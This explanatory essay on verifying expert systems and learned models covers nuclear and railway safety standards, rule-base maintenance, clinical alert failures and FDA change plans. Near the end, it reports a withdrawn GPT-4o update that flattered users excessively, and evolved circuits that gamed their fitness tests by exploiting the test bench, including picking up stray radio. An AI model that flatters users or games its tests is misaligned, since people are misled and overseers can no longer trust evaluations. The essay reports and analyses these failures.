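*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* argues that regulators should require fuller studies of how doctors and nurses react to a program's output. One such study could plant known errors among the program's recommendations on past cases and count how many the doctors follow. This would directly measure whether doctors catch a program's errors, as the FDA's exemption has assumed since the 1980s, but the guidance does not recommend such a test for meeting the fourth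 condition.

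## How did nuclear, process and aviation authorities decide how much checking was enough?

Many expert systems in power stations and chemical plants interpreted readings and recommended actions to operators, much as MYCIN did for doctors. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller describe two from the nuclear industry in *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*. System A helped operators of a boiling water reactor choose and follow the right emergency procedure, and the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan installed a version of it. System B ran at the emergency operations centre of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). During an incident at a pressurized water reactor, it showed the commission's safety team the state of critical safety functions, such as control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat.

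In the chemical industry, DuPont's FALCON diagnosed plant faults as they happened. A descendant, Falconeer, monitored instruments and operations at an FMC plant in Tonawanda, New York. According to Control Global, FMC wanted operators to start the process themselves and hand it to a control computer once it was running steadily. Such tools stayed uncommon. AIChE's *Optimal Automated Process Fault Analysis* (2013), a book by developers of FALCON's successor method, attributes this to cost, poor performance and the difficulty of modelling a plant in enough detail.

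Some expert systems did more than give advice. In 1991 the consultants Greg Stanley and Associates listed supervisory control and emergency shutdown among the proven uses of online expert systems. A DuPont patent, *Process control system with reconfigurable expert rules and control modules*, covers systems that combine expert systems with process control.

An expert system that advises an operator needs less checking than one that takes control itself only if the operator can catch its mistakes. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, a 1990 conference paper, recommended that validation tests check whether the human really keeps control when using the system. The FDA assumed such control in its exemption for medical software.

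### 153 techniques and 52 kinds of defect

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, published an early method in 1988, when few expert systems were in operational use anywhere. *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications* combined new techniques for expert systems with whatever conventional checking could contribute. In 1990 EPRI and the NRC started a joint project. Its main concern, according to *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, was the knowledge base, meaning the rules and other stored knowledge of the field.

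The project's contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), completed the eight volumes of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* in 1995. The summary volume assesses 153 conventional checking techniques against 52 types of defect. SAIC found that the techniques suited every component of an expert system except the knowledge base.

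This division makes sense. An inference engine is an ordinary program with a precise job, so a tester can give it facts and rules and work out which rule it should fire. But a rule that gives the wrong pressure for opening a valve can be well formed, and only someone who knows the plant would notice the error.

According to the Electric Power Research Institute's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, each conventional technique covered 2 to 52 types of conventional defect, and each type was covered by 21 to 50 techniques. These counts do not measure the proportion of real defects that a technique would find, and a project would not have the resources to use all 153 techniques.

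### Choosing a package for a plant adviser

To narrow the choice, SAIC wrote 16 packages of methods. A user selects one by answering three questions:

- **How stringent must the checking be?** The user judges the system's complexity and the integrity it needs, and assigns it to one of three classes. Class 1 is the strictest.
- **What stage has development reached?** The options are requirements, design and implementation.
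- **What needs testing?** It may be the whole system, the knowledge base, a highly reusable part such as the inference engine, or conventional software.

Suppose engineers expand the four cooling rules into an adviser with 300 rules that reads live sensors. The operator decides whether to follow its advice, and a separate device shuts the plant down if the coolant gets too hot. The engineers might judge that this calls for Class 2. They have written the rules but not tested them, so they choose the package for a Class 2 knowledge base at the implementation stage.

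The package lists the recommended methods in order and the assurance each provides. It also covers the qualifications the checking team needs, how thoroughly to apply each method, what to measure, and when to accept, conditionally accept or reject the system. The engineers then repeat the selection for the inference engine, for the software that reads the sensors, and for the whole system.

If they later let the adviser open the bypass valve directly and removed the separate shutdown device, a wrong conclusion could damage the plant before anyone intervened. Class 1 would then be easier to justify, even though the rules would be the same. Two teams could reasonably disagree about the class, and a team under pressure to finish has a reason to choose the less demanding one.

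### Six kinds of scenario

After this testing, the guidelines call for validation scenarios, which are realistic runs of the complete system in situations known to be difficult. Mirsky and colleagues contacted 11 organisations and reviewed 29 documents to find out how the nuclear industry chose these scenarios. They found no standard, regulation or guideline on the number or type of scenarios, so they drew up rules from 39 cases of existing practice.

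They named six types of scenario. The examples in the last column are for the imagined cooling adviser.

| Type | Where the expected result comes from | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT | Measurements from an operating plant | Instruments fail or drift, and most records are of normal operation | Replay the sensor log from a past pump failure |
| TEST | Measurements from an experimental facility | The facility is usually smaller than a real plant | Block a pipe in a small cooling rig |
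| BASICS | A textbook calculation | Real plants are rarely so simple | Halve the flow at constant heat output, which should double the coolant's temperature rise |
| CODE | Another program that has already passed its checks | The other program may be wrong | Compare the results with an established plant simulator |
| LICENSING | Cases that regulators require or recommend | The cases are deliberately pessimistic | Simulate a sudden break in the main coolant line |
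| REGRESSION | Trusted cases from an earlier version or similar program | They may not exercise new functions | Rerun the old cases after changing rule 4 |

For new software, Mirsky and colleagues ranked the scenario types by how closely each represents a real plant, in the order PLANT, TEST, BASICS, CODE, LICENSING. Users should take as many scenarios as they can from one type before moving on to the next, but must include any LICENSING scenarios that apply. After a minor modification, REGRESSION comes first, because it checks that the change has not disturbed anything else.

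Good PLANT scenarios were scarce. For System A, the researchers chose six from published investigations of reactor incidents, including a partial failure of the emergency shutdown at Browns Ferry. They found nothing suitable under TEST, BASICS or CODE, so they added ten LICENSING scenarios, such as a break in a main steam line. For System B, they chose eight PLANT scenarios, six BASICS and twelve LICENSING. Each BASICS scenario targeted one critical safety function. For example, if five control rods are stuck out of the reactor and boron injection fails, the system should report a problem with control of the nuclear reaction.

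Mirsky and colleagues recommended testing each system on a minimum of 12 to 20 scenarios. They gave no statistical reason for this number and acknowledged that there was "no quantifiable way" to assure that a set was adequate. They could point to industry practice, where most programs had been tested on about 10 to 70 scenarios, though one had been tested on more than 3,800. Nearly all the programs they surveyed belonged to Class 2, and they were less confident in their advice for Class 1, where mistakes could do the most harm.

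Accepting a system was also a matter of judgement, because its results had to be in "reasonably close agreement" with the expected ones. An experienced nuclear engineer had to choose the final scenarios for both systems. The exercise showed that the method could produce a sensible list of scenarios, but it did not include a count of the faults they found.

SAIC also proposed a cheaper check of the knowledge base. A program would follow one chain of rules and describe each step in words, and a specialist would look for anything unreasonable. The program might also add a wrong condition to a rule to see whether the specialist corrected it. The method would let people who could not read the rule language check the rules, but nobody had built or tested it.

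### Did the guidelines cover neural networks and evolved programs?

According to the summary volume, the guidelines also apply to neural networks and genetic algorithms, a common kind of evolutionary search, because developers write many components of AI systems in conventional programming languages. This is true of the programs that train and run a neural network, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or millions of numbers set during training. The weights take the place of the knowledge base, the one component that conventional techniques did not suit.

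The extra methods for knowledge bases would not have filled this gap. A specialist can read a rule about high temperature and object to it, but a single weight has no meaning that a specialist could judge in this way. An evolved controller may be easier to read, like the two numbers in the tank example, but it still comes with no written reason for its values that a specialist could check.

The validation scenarios suit neural networks better because, as Mirsky and colleagues noted, they test what a system does, whatever its structure or method of development. A neural network could therefore go through all 16 of System A's scenarios. But in the guidelines, scenarios follow separate checks of the knowledge base and were not meant to sample the possible inputs widely. For a neural network, the scenarios would have to make up for the missing checks.

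Training also leaves fewer plant records for testing. If engineers train a network on the Browns Ferry incident, or use the incident in an evolutionary search's fitness function, good results on it are only weak evidence of how the system will handle the next one. System A had only six suitable incidents, so engineers would have had few to divide between training and testing. The guidelines' claim to cover these technologies was therefore reasonable for the surrounding software and the scenarios, but they had no adequate method for checking the learned part.

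### What IEC 61508 advises against

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It has shaped separate standards for railways, machinery and the process industries. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, which is the reverse of the NRC's class numbering.

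Table A.2 in the standard's software part rates software design techniques at each level. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, quote the row on artificial intelligence for fault correction, which is rated "NR", not recommended, at SIL 2, 3 and 4. According to *AI at work* (2021), the table makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) links the rating to properties that AI could make harder to achieve, such as predictable behaviour, understandable software and a testable design. It also describes AI as banned at high integrity levels in other industries, under the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the aviation standard DO-178C.

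Developers may use a technique that IEC 61508 marks "not recommended" if they give their reasons during safety planning and the assessor agrees (IEC, 1997 draft). In practice, they may struggle to find an assessor who will agree.

It is also debatable whether the row applies to most machine learning. If a cooling plant's temperature sensor fails and an AI program decides how the control system should carry on without it, the program is correcting a fault, and the row clearly applies. But a neural network that routinely estimates temperature from camera images is part of the control function, and Braband and Schäbe argue that the row does not address this use. The standard's explanatory text supports them, since it describes AI whose rules "might be derived directly from the specifications and checked against these", which fits an expert system much better than a neural network.

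This reading does not make approval easy, because the standard still requires predictable behaviour. Braband and Schäbe propose treating a learned model's mistakes as random failures and allocating them part of the failure rate that the SIL allows.

### How rare must a mistake be?

At safety integrity level (SIL) 4, a function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this railway requirement with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. On the Copenhagen Metro, SIL 4 functions included the interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements, while door control was at SIL 3.

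Accuracy and failure rate measure different things, but a rough calculation can compare a model's accuracy with the SIL 4 limit. A model that makes one decision a second and is right 99% of the time makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, there would be 0.000036 dangerous failures an hour, 3,600 times the limit. A separate safety device could reduce the danger, but engineers would then need evidence that the device worked.

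Braband and Schäbe use a simple classifier to show how a model's errors could enter a safety calculation. It sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. Suppose the measurements average 0 for left objects and 10 for right ones, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier puts the boundary at 5. The chance of misclassifying an object is then

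Φ(−5) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁷

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal value falls below a given number. In practice, the classifier must learn the averages and standard deviations from samples. If the true standard deviation is 1.1, the boundary is only 4.55 standard deviations from each average, and the chance of error rises to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Underestimating the spread by a tenth makes errors nearly ten times as common as the engineers expected. For a real neural network, nobody knows the true distribution, which is why Braband and Schäbe call their example academic.

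Developers could try to establish the failure rate from experience instead. If a system runs for *T* hours without a dangerous failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*T* per hour, provided that conditions stay the same. To show that the rate is below the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, they need 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, the figure Braband and Schäbe give. That would take one machine about 34,000 years, or a thousand machines about 34 years. Any change to the model during that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count.

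### Rules for learned models

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that tables of measures for each SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead, in which developers state a safety claim about a particular system and set out the argument and evidence for it. For a network that advises on cooling, they might argue that its training data covered every type of pump failure and that a separate device limits the harm from bad advice. This approach lets developers choose evidence that suits the model, but leaves more to the assessor, who must notice if the argument omits a hazard.

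ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the IEC have moved in a similar direction. Their 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI relied on conventional protection for safety-critical functions, such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), published in 2024, also deals with AI inside safety functions. It covers training data, testing of the model and the whole system, and changes in operating conditions that make a model less reliable. It also describes protective designs, such as limiting a model's outputs or switching to another system when the model malfunctions. A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so developers do not gain approval by following it. The two organisations have been working on a specification, TS 22440, that would set requirements.

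The IEC is revising IEC 61508. Its national committees finished voting in May 2025 on a draft third edition of the software part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which is scheduled for publication in September 2026. Railway standards writers have been more cautious. A 2026 draft amendment to *Railway Applications*, the standard for railway software, would add guidance on AI in uses that are not safety-critical and clarify how the rules apply to support tools.

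In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed proposals for approving some learned models in systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The proposals do not cover more autonomous systems. They keep conventional safety assessment and add what EASA calls learning assurance. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and test whether the trained model performs well on data it was not trained on. They would also have to consider what users need to know about the model's outputs and how to limit any remaining risk.

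The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint standard for a development process that could supply such evidence. The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and finish training before they enter service. It would not cover a model that kept learning in flight, because the model's behaviour could change after the approval tests.

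## What happened when a checked rule base was changed?

Test results remain valid if a system is left unchanged after approval, but few expert systems could stay unchanged for long. Products and laboratory methods changed, and users kept finding cases that the rules got wrong. After every correction, developers had to decide how much of the earlier checking was still valid.

### How the effects of one rule spread

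Suppose the cooling adviser contains the first two of these invented rules, and an engineer adds the third:

1. If coolant flow is low and the pump is running, then the line is blocked.
2. If the line is blocked and the temperature is high, then recommend shutting the plant down.
3. If the pump is vibrating, then the line is blocked.

The engineer wrote rule 3 after a night when a partial blockage made the pump vibrate while the flow and temperature still read normal. She reruns that night's readings, and the program now correctly reports a blockage. A month later, a worn bearing makes the pump vibrate on a hot afternoon. The program uses rule 3 to conclude that the line is blocked. That conclusion satisfies rule 2, so the program recommends shutting down the plant even though the line is clear.

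The three rules do not contradict or duplicate each other, so a checker such as KB-REDUCER would report nothing. Whoever wrote rule 2 could assume that a blocked line always came with low flow. Adding rule 3 made that assumption false, although rule 2 itself did not change. In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton describe the general difficulty that changing one rule can affect how others behave, even though each is written separately.

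### XCON and GARVAN-ES1

Digital's configuration program XCON grew to about 6,200 rules in seven years, and its developers changed roughly half of them every year, or about 60 a week. Wright (1993) reports Digital's estimate that 40% to 50% of the program's product knowledge changed annually, and calls the upkeep XCON's most serious drawback after deployment. Some of this work was unavoidable, because a new disk drive needs new rules even if all the old ones are right.

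The program still performed well. According to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, but later needed expensive rewriting. The changes seem to have mainly created more work for Digital rather than wrong configurations.

GARVAN-ES1, built at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, added comments to thyroid test reports to help general practitioners interpret them. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, states that the system's developers maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. The system interpreted about 6,000 reports a year, using some 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. By then it had become so hard to change that developers could add only about two rules a day.

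Thyroid disease changes much less than a computer maker's catalogue, yet the corrections did not stop. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999) cites an account by Paul Compton, one of GARVAN-ES1's developers, of a project that always needed one more essential change.

Compton and Jansen blamed the way experts explain themselves. In their view, experts always justify a decision rather than report how they reached it, and the justification depends on the context in which somebody asks. The engineer in the cooling example had a good reason to cite the vibration that night, because it distinguished a blocked line from a normal one, but it was a poor reason on the hot afternoon, when the alternative was a worn bearing. Her rule recorded the justification without the alternatives she had been comparing.

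### Comparing a new rule with its neighbours

TEIRESIAS, the Stanford program that helped experts trace MYCIN's wrong answers, also examined new rules as experts entered them. As Suwa and colleagues describe the method, TEIRESIAS first grouped MYCIN's existing rules by the quantity they set. It then built a rule model for each group, a profile that included the conditions those rules generally used. When an expert added a rule, TEIRESIAS compared it with its group's profile and suggested any usual condition the rule lacked.

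Suppose 18 of 20 rules for identifying an organism mention where in the body the sample came from. If a new rule omits this condition, the program prompts the expert to check whether it was forgotten. The check catches accidental omissions, but it measures only how closely a rule resembles the others. An expert may have good reason to write an unusual rule, and a wrong rule that includes the usual conditions passes the check. In the cooling plant, such a program might suggest adding low flow to rule 3. The engineer would reject the suggestion because she wrote the rule for a blockage with normal flow.

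The profiles also depended on a nearly complete rule base. ONCOCIN's checker worked out the relevant conditions again each time, and after a change it could recheck just the affected rules. The Cytoxan table described earlier came from such a check. A developer had added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether this had introduced errors.

Digital tried to reduce interactions between rules by designing a more restrictive language, RIME, for XCON's successor. Each RIME rule belonged to a particular subtask and to one step in a fixed cycle, such as proposing actions, eliminating some or carrying one out. A developer adding a rule for a disk drive would know which step it belonged to and which other rules were active then. In XCON, much of the order in which rules ran had depended on how the engine chose between eligible rules. The same kind of dependence caused the worst fault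 in NASA's backpack prototype.

RIME could make a misplaced rule easier to spot, but it could not do the same for a rule that put a drive in the wrong cabinet. A 1987 assessment considered how much easier XCON's successor might be to maintain, but Digital was still writing the new system, so it had no maintenance record to compare with XCON's.

### A ripple-down correction

Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep each justification in its context. In their ripple-down rules, the expert always adds an exception beneath a faulty rule instead of editing it. The program stores the case that prompted the exception, known as a cornerstone case.

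Gaines and Compton work through a correction from the rebuilt GARVAN-ES1. Each rule's name gives the case that prompted it and the code of its diagnosis, so rule 25.11 came from case 25 and gives diagnosis 11. The tests measure T3 and FTI, which are indicators of thyroid hormone, and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The program tries the rules in the order shown, and the last rule that succeeds decides the diagnosis.

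| Rule | Conditions | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | None (default) | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 1.46 | T3 high, TSH high, FTI normal, on antithyroid treatment | Fails | Fails |
| 2.32 | T3 low, FTI low | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 25.11 | TSH high | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 41.15 (new) | Patient recorded as sick | Fails, so diagnosis 11 stands | Succeeds, giving diagnosis 15 |

Before the correction, the program gave case 41 diagnosis 11, but the right answer was 15. The repair took four steps:

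1. The program identified rule 25.11 as the source of the error, because it was the last rule to succeed.
2. It retrieved case 25, the stored case for that rule, and listed how the two patients differed.
3. The expert chose one difference, that the patient in case 41 was recorded as sick.
4. The program added this as an exception under rule 25.11 and stored case 41 with it.

The new rule can affect only patients who would otherwise have received their diagnosis from rule 25.11. A patient with normal hormone levels never reaches it. Developers can also use the stored cases as permanent tests. Richards quotes Compton and Jansen's requirement that developers check all the cornerstone cases after every change. This is similar to the REGRESSION scenarios in the nuclear guidelines.

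This limits but does not eliminate the damage from a bad correction. The new rule may also change the diagnosis of other sick patients who correctly received diagnosis 11, and nothing would reveal this if none of them is a cornerstone case. The result therefore depends on the expert's choice of condition. Kang, Preston and Compton, in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, tested this by replacing the human expert with a program. When the program chose distinguishing conditions at random, the rule bases made more errors than when it used some knowledge of the field.

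The original method also allowed only one conclusion per case, but many patients need several comments. Kang and colleagues evaluated a version that allows several conclusions. In this version, a new rule may have to exclude many stored cases. The expert picks a condition that distinguishes the new case from one of them, and the program drops every stored case the condition excludes. They repeat this until no conflicting case remains.

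Ripple-down rules avoid the trouble in the cooling example partly because their conclusions do not normally serve as conditions for other rules. Richards describes a later version, nested ripple-down rules, that lets developers define a concept once and use it in other definitions. Reusing conclusions saves work but brings back the interactions that the original method removed. The designers of the nested version acknowledged that changing one concept could make the rest of the knowledge base inconsistent.

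### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

Developers used ripple-down rules to rebuild GARVAN-ES1 as about 550 simpler rules, and could add ten an hour instead of two a day. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because they had already studied the subject for years. PEIRS, which wrote comments on chemical pathology reports at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney, was a better test because most of its rules were new.

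*Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that PEIRS was in routine use from 1991 to 1995 and grew from about 200 rules to about 2,000. Pathologists wrote more than 950 of the rules in nine months of operation, without programming skills or extra staff. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, which a pathologist then checked.

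Menzies reports that the system was 99% accurate over about a fifth of human biochemistry and took a few minutes a day to maintain. Because pathologists both wrote the rules and judged the comments, the accuracy figure may largely measure agreement with the department's own opinions. MYCIN's evaluators had found that specialists elsewhere could disagree a great deal. The short maintenance time is more firmly established, because later systems also needed little maintenance.

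Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company founded by members of the PEIRS group and others, sold the method to other laboratories. In one of its rule bases, which reached 3,000 rules over eight years, experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) used the company's activity logs to show that experts kept adding rules for years, and that the time per rule did not increase as the rule base grew. In GARVAN-ES1, by contrast, additions had become slower and harder. The evidence for the method comes mostly from people connected with it, and Compton holds a small share in the company.

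Compton's group also wanted the program to warn users about cases it might not handle. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* proposes that a system should ask for help when a case is beyond its competence. Richards describes one such method, in which the program records the range of values seen with each interpretation and warns the pathologist when a new case falls outside that range. This method might catch a patient unlike any stored case, but it also raised needless warnings until the developers added filters.

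PEIRS went out of use because the hospital's new information system could not send it cases or receive its comments, not because its rules had failed. Menzies points to a related weakness in ripple-down rules, which test conditions such as "TSH is high" but rely on separate software to determine what counts as high. If a laboratory changes that threshold, the same patient's case may follow a different path through the rules even though nobody has edited them.

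### Alerts that stopped without notice

Rules that prompt doctors during routine care later failed in this way at American hospitals. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Adam Wright and colleagues, 2016) investigated four cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

| Alert | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone | The drug's internal code, in another system | The alert stopped for patients with the new code |
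| Lead screening for two-year-olds | Somebody accidentally edited the rule | The alert stopped |
| Many different reminders | An upgrade of the health record software | Unwanted alerts appeared |
| Antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin | An external drug classification system malfunctioned | Doctors received the suggestion for patients already taking such a drug |

The amiodarone rule was medically sound and nobody had altered it, but it checked for the drug's old code, and new prescriptions carried a different one. Patients with older prescriptions continued to trigger alerts, so the number of alerts fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. The fault lasted more than three years, until one of the researchers happened to demonstrate the alert and it did not appear.

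How long a fault lasts depends heavily on whether it produces unwanted alerts or stops needed ones. Doctors can see and report unwanted alerts, but they have nothing to report when an alert doesn't appear. Wright and colleagues concluded that alerts that failed to fire were particularly hard to detect, and that malfunctions often lasted for long periods. They also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had them at least once a year.

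Rerunning old cases might not have exposed the amiodarone fault. A test patient stored before the change would have carried the old code, so the test would have passed while the alert failed for new patients. A hospital can instead count how often each alert fires and investigate any unexplained fall, or create new test patients through the same screens that doctors use. Menzies and Pecheur note that maintaining a set of tests is difficult and expensive even for simple systems, and here the tests needed updating although the rule had not changed.

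### Replacing a learned model

Developers usually correct a neural network by training it further on examples of the right behaviour. This can change every weight, including those that affect unrelated answers. Developers cannot attach the correction beneath one faulty rule and know which earlier cases it might affect. Rerunning the search for an evolved controller creates a similar problem, because the new design may share little with the old one.

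A new model can have a higher average score than the old one and still make new mistakes. Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and its replacement gets 920. The replacement might have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 80 and introduced 60. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) calls each new error a negative flip. For a user who has learned which cases the old model handles well, 60 negative flips may matter more than the overall gain.

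*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported larger changes. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, on the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. In a programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. The code could still be correct, but software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working.

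In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had done well in standard evaluations and user trials. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery, and a stored set of test cases can catch only changes in the behaviour it covers.

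Medical regulators face this problem whenever a manufacturer wants to retrain an approved device. In 2022 the US Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

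- **A description of the modifications**, specific enough for the agency to assess them.
- **A modification protocol**, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users.
- **An impact assessment**, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

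Suppose a company plans to retrain a mammography program for a new type of scanner. Before retraining, it must decide which images to keep for testing and how well the new version must perform. If the new version falls short, the company cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan, such as extending the program to another disease, generally needs a separate review.

Setting the criteria in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing a favourable test after seeing the results. But if the criteria require only that the new version detect as many cancers overall as the old one, it could pass while missing some that the old version found. The manufacturer could add a limit on these negative flips and have radiologists examine each one before release. Even a well-designed plan mainly covers the manufacturer's own changes, so a hospital that changes its scanner settings or drug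 codes still needs its own way to notice when the program stops working.

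## Why did some evolved designs pass their tests and fail elsewhere, and how did others earn approval?

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex to tell two tones apart. It made no visible errors on the patch of chip where he evolved it. However, some of the parts it needed had no connection to its output, so nobody reading the circuit diagram would have expected them to matter.

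### A circuit evolved on one chip

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. He worked with a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could combine signals from its four neighbours and pass the result on. Each candidate in the search was a string of 1,800 bits that specified the whole corner.

The circuit had to output 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The tones were square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, whose cycles last 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. Telling them apart would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson supplied none. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish cycles at least tens of thousands of times longer than that.

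The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, gave a reading *i* for each burst. The fitness function was

*F* = (1/10) × | *k*₁ Σ*i* (1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ Σ*i* (10 kHz bursts) |

The score therefore rose as the average outputs for the two tones moved apart. Thompson made the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ slightly different so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, a quirk of the integrator gave such circuits a few points, and the search got stuck on them. In earlier attempts he had recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and those searches failed because slight improvements did not raise the score.

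The best candidate in the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Scoring took five seconds per candidate, so 5,000 generations of 50 candidates took about two weeks of continuous testing.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold the output of each cell in turn at a constant value and leave it fixed if the score did not fall. Fixing any of the remaining 32 of the 100 cells lowered the score. Some of these had no path for sending a signal to the output, yet the circuit performed much worse when one of them was fixed. He suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. An engineer who removed the unconnected cells to tidy the design, much as a developer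 might delete a redundant rule, would have broken the circuit.

The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. The chip had stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C during the search, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady.

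When he loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on other chips of the same model, since no two have exactly the same delays and capacitances, but he did not test one, so the size of that loss is unknown.

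### An oscillator that picked up radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a search that went wrong more completely. Paul Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them.

Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a search that rewarded only oscillation had nothing to select. Layzell therefore gave points for the strength of the output, even if it was only noise, and further points for a steady frequency near the 25 kHz target. Half of his 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of that frequency.

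Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers in the laboratory, with the tracks of the printed circuit board serving as an aerial. Each test lasted only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough for that long to earn a good score. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close.

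Even genuine oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because current leaked to earth through it. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the output frequency by as much as 30%.

### Why selection keeps such accidents

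A design's score depends partly on the test conditions, including the particular chip, the temperature, the power supply and the equipment in the room. A search on one test bench looks for the design that scores highest under that bench's conditions, but the engineer wants one that scores well under all the conditions it will meet in use. Selection compares only scores, so points gained by exploiting a nearby soldering iron count as much as points gained through sound design. The resulting design can therefore depend on anything that stayed constant during the search.

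Human designers of digital circuits avoid most of this by leaving out physical effects: they treat a gate's output as 0 or 1 and use a clock so that small differences in delay do not matter. Thompson removed those restrictions to see whether a search could use the silicon more efficiently than a person could. His 32-cell circuit suggests that it can, though he conceded that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

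His proposed remedy was to vary the conditions. He planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer. An invented example with three chips shows how this changes the winner:

| Design | Chip 1, 31 °C | Chip 2, 10 °C | Chip 3, 50 °C | Average | Worst |
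|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Design X wins if the search uses only chip 1, but Y wins if it uses all three. The choice also depends on how the engineer combines the scores. With ten chips, a design that scores 1.00 on nine and 0.20 on the tenth averages 0.92, which beats a design that scores 0.90 on all ten. If one failure in ten is unacceptable, it is better to select by the worst score.

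The 1996 results gave some reason for hope, since the circuit worked across the whole ten-degree range used during the search and the population adapted quickly to a new corner of the chip. Thompson still thought success uncertain, because no set of chips and temperatures includes every combination. He pursued the idea in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

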